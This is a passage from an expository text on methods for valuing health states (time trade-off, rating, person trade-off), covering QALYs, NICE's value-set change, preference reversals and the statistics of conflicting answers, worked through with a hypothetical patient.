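People make these mistakes more often with TTO. The Dutch students misordered 12.5% of the two closest pairs with rating and 17.8% with TTO. For pairs six levels apart, which are hard to confuse, the figures were 0.4% and 3.0%. In the Rotterdam survey, violations averaged 9.4% for ratings, 13.6% for ten-year TTO and 16.1% for the life-expectancy version. In the Danish interviews, Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues found the fewest inconsistencies in ranking and the most in TTO. People with more schooling made fewer inconsistencies in all three tasks.

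The layout of the tasks again favoured ratings. The Rotterdam respondents ranked the states first, and the rating screen showed the states in that order. In most of the surveys that Craig and colleagues analysed, people rated the cards while their ranking was still in front of them, and the interviewer shuffled the cards before the TTO task. The Slovenian survey didn't allow ratings that contradicted the ranking. Ratings may therefore have a low error rate partly because people copied their rankings.

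Across the eight countries, people gave equal values to between 3% and 19% of pairs of states in the TTO task, compared with 1% to 8% in the rating task. Some TTO ties occur because the task uses coarser steps, and others because some people refuse to trade any time for several mild states. The Rotterdam analysis counted a tie as consistent even when one state was clearly better, so TTO had more violations there even though ties were excluded.

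The two methods can also order states differently when logic doesn't determine which state is better. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two sets of values put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The Danish respondents' ratings and TTO values had an average tau of 0.60. Without ties, that would mean that a typical person's ratings and TTO values put 80% of pairs in the same order and 20% in opposite orders. Many of those reversals probably involve states with similar values. A smooth curve linking average ratings to average TTO values can fit well even when individuals order states differently under the two methods.

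Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues report that two studies from the 1970s lost more than a fifth of their data by excluding inconsistent respondents. Excluding these respondents also tends to leave a more educated sample, and it doesn't correct mistakes that leave the states in the right order.

### Predicting which lives people prefer

A method can produce steady, orderly values that still don't describe what people want. Researchers can check whether they do by using each person's values to predict a choice between options, then asking the person which option they prefer.

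Ruth's two values for 11122 predict opposite choices between ten years in that state and seven years in full health. The ten years are worth 5.5 QALYs by her rating, so she should choose the seven healthy years, but 8.5 by her TTO value, so she should choose the ten years. If she ranks several such lives, her order will match one set of predictions more closely than the other.

Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997) ran this kind of test in *Standard gamble, time trade-off and rating scale*, comparing the order implied by QALYs from each method with the order people gave when ranking directly. QALYs based on TTO matched the direct rankings significantly better than QALYs based on ratings or the standard gamble. This was true both for the average individual correlation and when they combined everyone's rankings by majority vote or by the Borda rule, which gives each option points according to its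 place in each person's list.

This test is stricter than checking whether a method ranks health states correctly, because the lengths of the lives also constrain the values. If Ruth prefers ten years in the state to seven healthy years, but prefers nine healthy years to ten in the state, then under the standard QALY model her value for the state lies between 0.7 and 0.9. A rating of 0.55 would fail even if it ranked the state correctly among the others.

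TTO has an advantage in this test because ranking lives and trading years both require people to weigh length of life against health, and rating does not. A reluctance to accept a shorter life could affect both tasks in the same way and go unnoticed. But a QALY calculation involves the same trade-off, so the test is relevant for that purpose. It is the best evidence here that TTO values can describe respondents' preferences more accurately than ratings do, even though respondents agree less on them.

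### Why the same person gives both answers

Robinson, Dolan and Williams (1997), in *Valuing health states using VAS and TTO*, interviewed 43 participants in the large British valuation survey about the reasons for their answers. People asked to explain earlier answers may invent reasons they didn't have at the time, and the 43 were a small fraction of the survey's 3,395 participants. Still, their accounts fit two patterns in the larger datasets.

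People often rate a state above dead but treat it as worse than dead in the TTO task. Craig and colleagues found that TTO produced more worse-than-dead answers than rating or ranking did. When many of the 43 rated a state above dead, they did not mean that they would prefer ten years in it to dying at once. An important reason was that they had ignored how long the state would last. Someone who pictures a dreadful few weeks may rate them above being dead, then choose death over ten years in that state. Her answers are about different outcomes, so neither has to be a mistake.

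Mentioning the duration isn't enough to prevent this. The British protocol told respondents at the ranking stage, immediately before the ratings, that each state would last ten years and end in death. Every TTO question includes the duration, but respondents can place a card on the rating line without remembering it.

The other pattern is that some people rate a state below full health but refuse to give up any time to avoid it. In the interviews, some respondents would not shorten their lives at all until a state became bad enough to cross what Robinson and colleagues call a "threshold of tolerability". The British interview let people trade weeks, so the size of the time units is unlikely to fully explain these refusals.

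Someone with such a threshold can sincerely rate a state at 80 and give it a TTO value of 1, because she finds it unpleasant but not unpleasant enough to die sooner to avoid it. But the QALY model doesn't account for the threshold. In the model, curing a state with a value of 1 produces no benefit, however many years she would otherwise spend in it, and every state above her threshold gets the same value. If half of a group refuse to trade and the other half give the state 0.85, the mean is 0.925, close to the students' TTO values for mild states.

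Older people gave severe states lower TTO values than younger people did. In the interviews, they were less likely to find the task for states worse than dead believable. In the British survey, that task involved a full recovery after years in the state. This explained only part of the difference, and older people may also have been less willing to spend their next ten years in poor health. The Rotterdam survey found no effect of age, but neither of its TTO tasks had a separate procedure for states worse than dead, so an implausible recovery could not have influenced the answers.

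## Choosing a method for a given purpose

Ratings tend to put states in a more consistent order, while TTO has done better at predicting which lives people prefer, so the choice depends on what the numbers are for. The questions below are best answered in order, because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary.

| Question | Answer | What it rules in or out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a ranking enough? | Yes | Ask for a ranking or paired choices. Numbers add nothing. |
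| | No | A plain ranking is out, because the gaps must be comparable. |
| Must the scale include death? | Yes | Rating works only if people also rate dead. Paired choices need an extra anchoring step. |
| | No | Leave death out and avoid the trouble with states worse than dead. |
| Is time a sensible currency? | Yes | TTO is the natural choice. |
| | No | TTO is out. Use rating or paired choices, or have people trade something else. |
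| Whose values count? | The person affected | Ask her. Published value sets are out. |
| | The public | Ask a representative sample, most of whom have never been in the states. |
| What can respondents manage? | They have an interviewer | Every method is possible. |
| | They answer alone | Prefer rating or paired choices, since TTO data suffer without an interviewer. |
| What will the result decide? | The same thing under any method | Use the cheapest method. |
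| | It depends on the method | Justify the method and report the result under another one too. |

Time trade-off is a sensible method when the outcome lasts for years and the decision involves length of life. A broken wrist meets neither condition, because it heals in weeks and few people would shorten their lives to avoid one.

The last question can save a lot of work. Ruth's cure costs £13,300 or £40,000 per QALY, depending on which of her two answers is used. A payer with a limit of £50,000 per QALY would fund it either way, so it doesn't need to argue about methods.

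### One patient's symptoms

A hypothetical patient, Daniel, has fatigue, nausea, itching and poor sleep, and his doctor wants to know which to treat first. Only Daniel's own values matter for this decision, and a ranking is enough. The four symptoms form six pairs, so the doctor can ask about every pair in a few minutes: "If we could get rid of only one of these two, which would it be?"

TTO would be a poor choice. Daniel might refuse to give up any of his life to escape any of the four symptoms, in which case they would all tie at 1. Ratings would probably put the symptoms in a usable order, but he might round both nausea and itching to 40, and the doctor would have to ask him to compare those two anyway.

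The doctor should also check that Daniel is ranking the improvements treatment can achieve. He may find fatigue worse than itching, yet prefer the drug for itching if it would stop the itch completely and the other drug would only slightly reduce the fatigue. With two drugs, the doctor can describe both results and ask which he prefers. If each of four symptoms could end up at any of three levels, there would be 81 possible results, too many to rank. The doctor can then ask Daniel to rate how much each improvement matters, add up the ratings, and check the totals against one or two direct choices.

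### Health values for a public payer

A public payer compares treatments for different diseases, including some that lengthen life. It therefore needs a scale on which equal differences represent equal changes in value, being dead scores zero, and health can be traded against length of life. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments offer the health service good value for money. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), its manuals call for values that reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public and come from a choice-based method. Requiring a choice-based method excludes direct rating but allows TTO, the standard gamble and discrete choice experiments.

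NICE also prefers the EQ-5D questionnaire for all adults, so that its decisions are consistent. Without such rules, the makers of Ruth's two treatments could each choose the method that most favors their own product, with ratings submitted for the cure and TTO values for the life-extending drug.

A single questionnaire used across diseases suits some better than others. Dawoud, Lamb and colleagues (2022) report in *Capturing what matters* that the EQ-5D works well for most conditions but may not for hearing problems, some eye diseases, schizophrenia or dementia. A company that wants to use another measure has to show that the EQ-5D is inappropriate. For a rare disease with little published research, the company can argue that the EQ-5D leaves out a dimension of health that matters to patients.

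For years, NICE turned EQ-5D answers into values using interviews from the early 1990s. It declined to use a value set for England published in 2018 after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and modelling, and it recommended a new study with stricter checks. NICE argues for the resulting UK values on the grounds that the population and its views have changed since the 1990s and that the methods have improved. Lamb (2026) reports that NICE confirmed the change in an interim methods statement on 27 August 2026, in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

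Before deciding, NICE commissioned a reanalysis of 39 past decisions to see what the new values would have done to them.

| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The worst states have almost the same value in the old set (−0.59) and the new one (−0.57). But *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, explains that the new values are higher on average and closer together, especially for mild and moderate states. Like raising the value of Ruth's state from 0.55 to 0.85, this makes extra years in the state count for more and escaping from it count for less.

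NICE cautions that the 59% comes from only 11 results, most of them for treatments with very small QALY gains, and that even a small price cut could substantially reduce the cost per QALY. The ABPI checked 71 appraisals and found the same general pattern. Lamb warns that patients could lose access to some medicines.

Both value sets come from choice-based interviews with the public, so NICE's rule narrows the range of methods but still allows the values to differ considerably. It is hard to say how much of the difference reflects changed views, because the new study used a different questionnaire and interview protocol, and OHE notes that either may have contributed. Better methods and checks are therefore a stronger argument for the new value set than a change in public views.

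### Sharing benefits among other people

People in a valuation interview consider what they want for their own lives, while a payer must decide how to divide benefits among strangers, and these two questions can get different answers. OHE points out that the new values favour treatments that extend life, yet many people asked how the health service should treat patients at the end of life would put better quality of life ahead of more time.

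In a person trade-off, respondents judge directly how to share health care among patients. They say how many people the health service would have to cure of one condition to do as much good as curing 100 people of another. *Trading people versus trading time* reports a study in which 64 members of the American public answered both person trade-off and time trade-off questions while thinking aloud.

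Most of the respondents began by comparing two 30-year-old friends, one facing 50 years with paraplegia and the other a shorter life in perfect health. Someone who thinks 40 healthy years would be just as good gives paraplegia a value of 40/50 = 0.8. If she cared only about total health, she should regard saving 100 healthy people as equal to saving 125 people with paraplegia, because 100/0.8 = 125. She should also regard it as equal to preventing 500 cases of paraplegia, because each prevented case gains only 0.2. The remaining respondents did the same exercise with severe shortness of breath and moderate leg pain.

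| Choice | Median number predicted from TTO | Median number given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save people with paraplegia, or save 100 healthy people | 130 | 100 |
| Prevent cases of paraplegia, or save 100 healthy people | 176 | 135 |
| Cure people of leg pain, or cure 100 of shortness of breath | 323 | 650 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. When choosing whose lives to save, 91% of respondents gave both groups equal weight, although only 25% of the TTO answers implied this. This may be because people thought about the two tasks differently. In the recordings, nearly half of these respondents imagined having paraplegia themselves during the TTO task, but only two people did so in the person trade-off. In the person trade-off, 68% mentioned principles such as the equality of lives or the wrongness of discrimination, compared with 5% in the TTO task.

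One woman would rather have lived less than a day in perfect health than 50 years with paraplegia, yet she considered the lives of people in perfect health and people with paraplegia equally important. These answers need not contradict each other, because a person can refuse a life for herself and still believe that people living it have an equal claim to rescue.

So we can't read a health value directly from a person trade-off. The first row implies that life with paraplegia is worth as much as life without it, a value of 1, while the second implies 1 − 100/135 = 0.26. Part of that gap may be chance, since the groups were small and also differed on the same TTO question, with medians equivalent to about 0.77 and 0.43. But the reasons people gave show that the question about saving lives measures more than health.

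A payer can build fairness into health-state scores or account for it separately. The health economist Erik Nord has argued for building it in from the start by scoring health states with person trade-off. NICE instead takes health values from the trade-offs people make for themselves, then multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe enough. Keeping fairness separate seems better, because a committee can then revise its view of fairness without interviewing the public about health again. But the multipliers need their own evidence, and OHE reports that its research found the current ones match public preferences poorly.

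The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease, has largely moved away from person trade-off. It uses disability weights, which reverse the QALY scale, so 0 is full health and 1 is a loss equivalent to death. In the 1990s, panels of health professionals set these weights by person trade-off. They answered both the life-saving and the prevention versions of the question and had to reconcile the results, which the paraplegia figures suggest was hard.

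For the 2010 study, Joshua Salomon and co-authors instead described two hypothetical people to about 30,000 respondents in household and web surveys and asked which person was healthier. People with little schooling could answer this question, and it was about health rather than whom to help. To anchor the scale, the web survey still used a form of person trade-off, asking some respondents to compare life-saving programmes with programmes that prevent illness.

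### An outcome with no natural duration

Suppose a hospital wants to know how bad it is for a patient when someone leaks her medical records. A time trade-off question would ask how many of ten years with this harm she would give up to avoid it. That makes little sense here, because the leak takes a moment and its effects may last a week or a lifetime. The hospital has to either use a method that involves no sacrifice, such as direct rating, or ask about giving up something other than time.

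Amounts of money are easy to understand, but the answers depend on what people can afford. If everyone would pay 1% of their income to prevent a leak, someone earning £20,000 would offer £200 and someone earning £100,000 would offer £1,000. A plain average would then give the richer patient's privacy five times the weight. Expressing offers as a share of income only partly solves this problem, because 1% is a greater sacrifice for someone who struggles to pay rent. The hospital must also decide whether to ask what patients would pay to prevent a leak or what they would accept as compensation. Asking about compensation usually produces larger amounts and implies that patients have a right to their privacy. Willingness to pay also had the lowest reliability of the methods in the Krabbe experiment, even though the students all worked from a student budget.

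Asking what risk people would accept avoids the effect of differences in wealth, but people have difficulty with probabilities. A patient might accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death to prevent a leak, but not 1 in 1,000. Few people have a clear feeling for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, though accepting the larger risk implies that the leak is ten times as bad. The hospital could instead ask about the risk of a milder harm, such as losing a job, and compare that harm with death in a second question. If a patient considers a leak as bad as a 20% chance of losing her job, and losing her job as bad as a 2% risk of death, her answers make the leak equivalent to a 0.4% risk of death. An error in either answer carries through to the result.

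Comparing groups of people brings in fairness, as the paraplegia study showed, and some respondents won't add up small harms. At least a quarter of those who compared leg pain with shortness of breath wanted everyone cured of shortness of breath before anyone was cured of leg pain. For them, no number of people with leg pain would have outweighed one person with shortness of breath, so their answers can't be usefully averaged.

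It is usually best to ask people for trade-offs in the same unit that the decision will use. If the hospital is setting a budget for security, it has to compare leaks with money at some point, so it may as well ask about money and report the answers by income. If it only wants to know whether leaks matter more to patients than long waits or cancelled operations, it can use paired choices, which don't need a common unit.

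### What each method asks of people

Direct rating needs the least equipment and staff. The Danish postal survey used no interviewers, although it lost 30% of its sample to missing and unusable answers. Valuing ten states with composite TTO takes over 11 minutes at the pace of the Rotterdam interviews, not counting the time spent teaching the task. EuroQol recommends 100 interviews per interviewer, so a study of 1,200 people needs 12 trained interviewers. Paired choices fall in between. People can answer them alone on a screen, but each answer contains so little information that researchers need many of them.

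*Preference Elicitation Using TTO and DCE*, an abstract by Pickard, Nazari and colleagues for a November 2026 conference, compares how hard people find two of these methods. In a US valuation study, 1,133 people completed 15 TTO tasks and 7 paired choices and reported how difficult each type was.

| Share who reported difficulty with | TTO | Paired choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the task | 3.8% | 1.5% |
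| Telling the health states apart | 29.2% | 4.0% |
| Deciding on an answer | 88.2% | 44.0% |

The last row makes TTO look worse than it is. A TTO search ends only when the two lives seem equally good, so the final decision ought to be hard. The difficulty of telling states apart is more worrying, because people who can't distinguish two states can't give them meaningfully different values.

Older people and those with less education or lower health literacy generally found both tasks harder, but personal characteristics explained very little of the variation. Researchers therefore can't choose a method based only on who will be in the sample. A small pilot in which people explain their answers would be more informative.

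### How many people to ask

The number of respondents depends on how much their answers vary. To estimate a mean to within m points with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = (1.96 × s / m)²

people, where s is the standard deviation of their answers. Suppose that on a 100-point scale s is 18.6 for TTO and 12.8 for rating, which is within the range of the Dutch students' answers. For a margin of 2 points, TTO needs (1.96 × 18.6 / 2)² ≈ 332 people and rating needs (1.96 × 12.8 / 2)² ≈ 157.

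Rating appears to need only half the sample that TTO needs for a 2-point margin of error, but 2 points on one scale are not equivalent to 2 points on the other. The students' mean TTO values for 11122 and 22233 were 41.1 points apart, and their mean ratings were 32.9 apart. A 2-point error in TTO is about 5% of that distance. To be as precise relative to the distance, the rating study needs a margin of 1.6 points, which takes about 246 people. For the mild states 12111 and 11122, the students' values were only 8.4 points apart by TTO but 13.2 apart by rating, so a rating study could tolerate a wider margin and use fewer than 157 people. Researchers should therefore base the sample size on the difference they need to detect, using pilot data on the states they are comparing.

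A small standard deviation also doesn't show that the mean is right. If everyone marked 50 for every state, a single respondent would be enough to give the exact mean, but the answers would be useless. A larger sample can't remove an error that respondents share. If loss aversion raises TTO values by ten points, a sample of 332 people will give a mean within about two points of the inflated value, and a sample of 3,000 will give one within about 0.7.

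## Finding out why two answers conflict

A larger sample will not show why Ruth valued the same state at 0.85 and at 0.55. A researcher who averages the two numbers or throws one away is guessing at the cause. There are four common explanations, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random error | Repeat both questions | The gap shrinks or changes direction |
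| A known bias | Work out which answer the bias should raise | The gap runs in that direction, and changes when the interviewer removes the cause |
| Two different questions, both understood correctly | Ask what she had in mind | She was thinking of different things |
| No settled preference | Ask in several equivalent wordings | Her answer follows the wording each time |

A person's two answers can conflict for several reasons at once. It makes sense to check for random error first, because it is enough to explain many of these conflicts.

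### How large a gap can random error produce?

Suppose a group's TTO values for one state have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a test-retest reliability of 0.8. Lasting differences between people then account for 80% of the variance and random error for the other 20%. The error in a single answer has a standard deviation of

0.25 × √(1 − 0.8) = 0.11.

When someone answers twice, each answer has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.11 = 0.16. About 95% of such differences should be smaller than 1.96 × 0.16 = 0.31. Someone could therefore answer 0.85 one month and 0.55 the next, by the same method, without having changed her mind.

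The formula needs test-retest reliability, so the coefficients from the Krabbe experiment won't do here.

Two methods usually have errors of different sizes. If these are e₁ and e₂, the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of √(e₁² + e₂²). Suppose that ratings, once converted to the same scale, have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.7. Their error is 0.15 × √0.3 = 0.08, and the limit becomes 1.96 × √(0.11² + 0.08²) = 0.27. Ruth's gap of 0.30 is just above this limit, so random error alone is unlikely to explain it.

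This limit assumes the two methods agree on average. If the whole group's TTO values are 0.20 higher than its ratings, Ruth's gap is only 0.10 larger than everyone else's. Random error easily explains the extra 0.10, but not the 0.20 that the group shares.

The limit also depends on the state. In the Rotterdam test of composite TTO, values had a standard deviation of 0.12 for the mild state 11221 and 0.61 for the severe state 53555. If reliability were 0.8 for both, the limit would be 0.15 for the mild state and 0.76 for the severe one, so a gap of 0.30 would be unusual only for the mild state. A researcher who checks ten states has about a 40% chance of finding at least one gap beyond its limit, even if random error is the only cause.

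Asking the questions four times by each method and averaging the answers would halve the error, lowering Ruth's limit from 0.27 to 0.14. This works only if the errors are independent. If she remembers her earlier answers, she will repeat their errors, so the interviewer should leave a few weeks between sessions and change the order of the states.

### When the gap has a direction

If random error were the only cause, about half of a group would have TTO values above their ratings and half would have values below. If 16 out of 20 people have TTO values above their ratings, something else is probably contributing, because random error alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 1% of the time.

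Loss aversion and scale compatibility both raise TTO values, while discounting lowers them. Ruth's TTO value is higher than her rating, which fits loss aversion. But this is weak evidence by itself, because most of the other cards on her rating line may have described milder states, which would have lowered her rating and produced the same gap.

The interviewer can separate these explanations by changing one suspected cause at a time. Reversing the TTO question tests for loss aversion, and having Ruth rate the state among different cards tests for a context effect. If she gives a lost year twice the weight of a gained one, the correction described earlier reduces her TTO value from 0.85 to 0.74. Random error could explain the remaining gap of 0.19, and the correction itself adds some error.

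### What did she have in mind?

Ruth might have understood both questions and answered both truthfully, but had different things in mind for each. Robinson and colleagues found in interviews with British respondents that some people forget how long a state lasts when they rate it. Others may consider things the interviewer never mentioned. Ruth might say that she rated how an ordinary day in pain would feel, but refused to give up more than eighteen months because her daughter is still at school.

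The interviewer can ask Ruth, "How long did you imagine the pain lasting?" and "Were you thinking about anyone else?" People sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so the interviewer can test her explanation by removing the factor she names and asking again. If Ruth was thinking of her daughter, the interviewer can ask her to repeat the trade as though nobody depended on her. If her value then falls to about 0.6, both original answers may have been correct, and the researcher has to decide whether a parent's reasons for staying alive belong in the value of a health state.

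### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known conflict between methods comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with the same or nearly the same expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. One pair was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
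- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Students rarely chose the riskier bet and put a higher price on the safer one, and 83% never did.

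Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random error could produce this pattern. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, r the chance of a slip when choosing, and s the chance of a slip when pricing. The share of answers with the expected reversal, minus the share with the opposite one, should then be

(2p − 1)(s − r).

If half the students truly prefer each bet, or if slips are equally likely in both tasks, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. They made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers. Slips can make one kind somewhat more common than the other when most people prefer the same bet and one task is more prone to slips. But if p is the share of students who truly prefer one of the bets, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295 to fit all the answers. It can't exceed 0.25, so slips alone can't account for the data.

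The reversals also persisted when people played for real money and repeated their answers. In another experiment, 14 students received long individual instructions, went through every choice and price three times, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that one student chose the safer bet on all three occasions and priced it at 400 points each time. His price for the riskier bet varied between 500, 650 and 550, but it was always higher.

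People may price one bet higher but choose the other because, when setting a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more students priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had no effect on which bet they chose. The possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

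### Choosing and matching

Reversals also occur without gambling. In a matching task, a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. TTO is a matching task, because the respondent supplies the number of healthy years. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared matching with choosing in several experiments, including one about road safety in Israel. About 600 people died in traffic accidents there each year. One programme would cut the number to 500 for $55 million, and the other would cut it to 570 for $12 million.

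When people chose between the two programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally good. Someone who wrote that the more effective programme would be equally good at $40 million should reject it at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people who filled in a number favoured the programme that saved more lives.

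The more effective programme saves 70 extra lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. People who choose between the programmes can decide that lives matter more than money and pick the one that saves more lives, without working out whether that is a good price. People who match have to decide how much money to trade for each life, so they give the two attributes more equal weight. Psychologists use the term "prominence effect" for the extra weight that people give to the more important attribute when they choose.

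*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option that was better on the main attribute most often when choosing, less often when rating options on a scale, and least often when matching. A rating and a TTO answer could therefore conflict because the two tasks encourage different ways of thinking, even if the respondent makes no mistakes in either.

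But most TTO interviews consist of a series of choices, so respondents may not treat them as matching. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the main attribute more weight when their aim is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. If so, hiding the aim of a TTO interview should bring its results closer to people's direct choices.

Robinson, Spencer and colleagues, in *Exploring differences between TTO and DCE in the valuation of health states*, tested this in an online survey of 2,022 people in the UK. Some did the usual time trade-off (TTO) task, which adjusts its offers until it finds a value for one health state, then moves to the next. For others, the task alternated between states, began with offers that didn't depend on previous answers, or did both. These changes made it harder to notice that the questions were leading to a point where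 two lives would be equally good.

Everyone then made six direct choices, each between two lives that should have been equally good according to their TTO answers. For example, someone who had valued one state at 0.6 and another at 0.8 might choose between 18 years in the worse state and 13.5 years in the better one, because 18 × 0.6 = 13.5 × 0.8. If TTO had captured people's preferences, about half of them should have chosen each life in a pair.

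For many pairs of health states, the values didn't match people's direct choices. In the group that did the usual task, the mean values of 12212 and 13122 were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.67, but 79% chose the life in 12212. In the group whose task best hid its aim, 76% did. Across all the choices, none of the altered versions agreed significantly better with direct choice than the usual one did.

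The answers of people who had given both states the same value suggest a different explanation. When choosing between lives of equal length, 35 of the 37 such people in the usual-task group chose 12212. They apparently thought one state was better, but their TTO answers didn't show it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that error in TTO blurs small differences, whereas in a direct choice people only have to see which state is milder. Refusal to trade also played a part, but it can't be the whole explanation, because only about half of those who valued 11121 and 21211 equally had refused to trade for both.

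Each state in the survey always appeared on the same side of the screen, so a habit of picking the left-hand life may have inflated the splits. Such a habit wouldn't explain why the splits were closer to even for the more severe states. The result is a warning for anyone who works out distances between states from paired choices. A split of 79 to 21 may only mean that the difference between two states is easy to see, although it normally counts as evidence that they are far apart.

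### Reversals that different weights can't explain

Changing the weight of an attribute can reverse a preference only if the options differ in at least two ways. *Preference Reversals* (Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1997) reports reversals between lives that differed only in length. Dutch students compared living ten years with migraine on five days a week to living twenty years with it. Many preferred the shorter life, presumably because they found the condition bearable for only so long. But when asked how many healthy years would be as good as each life, they usually gave a larger number for the longer one.

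Across this and similar experiments, including some about advanced breast cancer, 79 of the 103 people who preferred the shorter life still judged the longer life equivalent to more healthy years. The analysis covers only people who didn't want extra years in the state, so the 79 aren't a sample of the public. In ordinary states, where more years are better, the same habit would go unnoticed.

People seem to have a habit of taking a fixed proportion of whatever number the interviewer mentions. In the breast cancer experiments, people who reversed equated 25 years in the state with 13.9 healthy years on average, and 50 years with 27.2, which is about 55% each time. One participant explained, "One should take proportions here, shouldn't one?" People who give up the same share of a ten-year and a twenty-year life may therefore only be applying the same arithmetic to both questions. This undermines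 a common argument for TTO, in which researchers treat the equal shares as support for constant proportional trade-off.

Stalmeier and colleagues think direct choice gave the better information here. When they showed 27 students the conflict, 21 kept all their answers, and the few who made changes revised their numbers of healthy years, never their choice. The case for choice is convincing for very poor health states, where proportional arithmetic gives the wrong order, but weaker for mild ones, where the arithmetic at least ranks more good years above fewer.

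Choices can also conflict with each other. *A New Preference Reversal in Health Utility Measurement* (Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades, 2007; later published as *New evidence of preference reversals in health utility measurement*, 2009) describes home interviews with 300 Spanish adults about life after a stroke. Respondents ranked several health states and death. They then chose between two treatments, each with a 75% chance of full recovery. If treatment failed, the patient would die under one option and live in one of the ranked states under the other. Because the chance of recovery was the same, anyone who had ranked that state above death should have chosen the treatment that risked the state.

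When asked about a state in which the patient needs help with washing, eating or walking, 49 of 150 people ranked it above death but then chose the treatment that risked death. Only one person did the opposite. In a second study, 100 people ranked by repeated choice, picking the best card, setting it aside and picking again. For the same state, 33 people reversed in the expected direction and none in the other.

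Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades argue that such a one-sided pattern is unlikely to be random error. Lichtenstein and Slovic's calculation for bets supports them. If error alone explained the 2007 figures for this state, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.35 with ties left out, which is again impossible. But error plays some part. When interviewers re-interviewed 50 respondents two or three weeks later, only 10 of their 21 original reversals recurred, and 11 new ones appeared. All 50 gave the same ranking as before, so the changes came entirely from the choices between treatments.

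The two tasks may also have raised different concerns. Ranking death above a disability can feel like taking a position on euthanasia in a way that accepting a 25% risk of death doesn't. Or people choosing a treatment may have imagined the disappointment of waking up disabled after hoping for recovery, which someone who dies never feels. Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades suggest both explanations but tested neither. A natural next step would be to ask respondents for their reasons, because if the ethical explanation is right, they were answering different questions in the two tasks, and a payer must decide whether such concerns should count.

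### Do people construct preferences or discover them?

Researchers disagree about whether people have a definite value in mind before the interview. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question makes easy to think about. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade developed the same view, particularly for complex or unfamiliar decisions. The economist Charles Plott argued instead that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. On his view, psychologists get odd answers because the people they ask are inexperienced. The dispute matters wherever researchers ask about things people have never had to decide, including the moral questions AI developers put to raters.

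Gambling experiments have not settled the question. Collins and James (2015) recount that Plott and David Grether repeated the betting experiments in 1979 with changes designed to remove the reversals, but the reversals remained. James Cox and Grether later made them less common by having people value bets in markets with other participants. Plott's supporters can cite this as evidence of learning. But Collins and James note that the change turned an individual decision into a market one, and people in a market may match other people's prices without learning anything about their own preferences.

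The results from the students who played for real money don't settle the matter either. The students went over every bet three times, and before pricing the bets they had up to 12 practice trials in which they named a price and then sold or played the bet. Most reversed despite having some practice and feedback. But they didn't play the bets that counted until they had given all their answers, so Plott could reply that the practice trials were too few to learn from.

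Reversals alone don't prove that underlying values are unstable. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues asked people to choose between apartments and to rate each one's attractiveness. Preferences reversed between the tasks, but a model in which each person's values stayed constant could explain the answers, because the more important attribute affected choices more than ratings. If a model like this fits Ruth's answers, she may have a stable view of pain and anxiety that each method distorts in its own way. A good fit wouldn't prove that she does, since a flexible enough model can also fit answers that people made up on the spot.

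A better experiment would train people in different ways and compare the values they settle on. Researchers could randomly divide respondents into two groups and give both many TTO tasks with the same feedback, starting one group from low offers and the other from high offers. They would then test everyone with a new method. If people discover existing preferences, the two groups should converge, and so should each person's answers across methods. If people construct their preferences, the groups should settle on different values because they practised differently. Their answers may become just as steady in this case, so steadiness alone would not show which theory is right.

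This is hard to run in health research because nobody can live ten years in a state and then go back and choose again. A practical substitute is to compare people who have had a condition on and off, such as migraine, with people who have only read about it. If experience helps people discover what they prefer, the first group's ratings and time trade-off values should agree more closely than the second group's, once the researchers have allowed for each method's known biases. It doesn't matter for this test whether the first group's values are higher or lower than the second's.

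An interviewer can also test whether the starting offer affects a single respondent's answers. Suppose Ruth values her health state four times over several weeks, twice in a TTO search that starts at three healthy years and twice in one that starts at nine, in mixed order. If she gives 0.60 and 0.65 from the low start and 0.85 and 0.80 from the high one, her answers follow the starting offer. More repetitions would show whether the pattern is reliable. If it is, averaging her answers would give a steadier number, but one that depends on which starting offers the interviewer used.

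## Asking respondents to resolve their own conflicts

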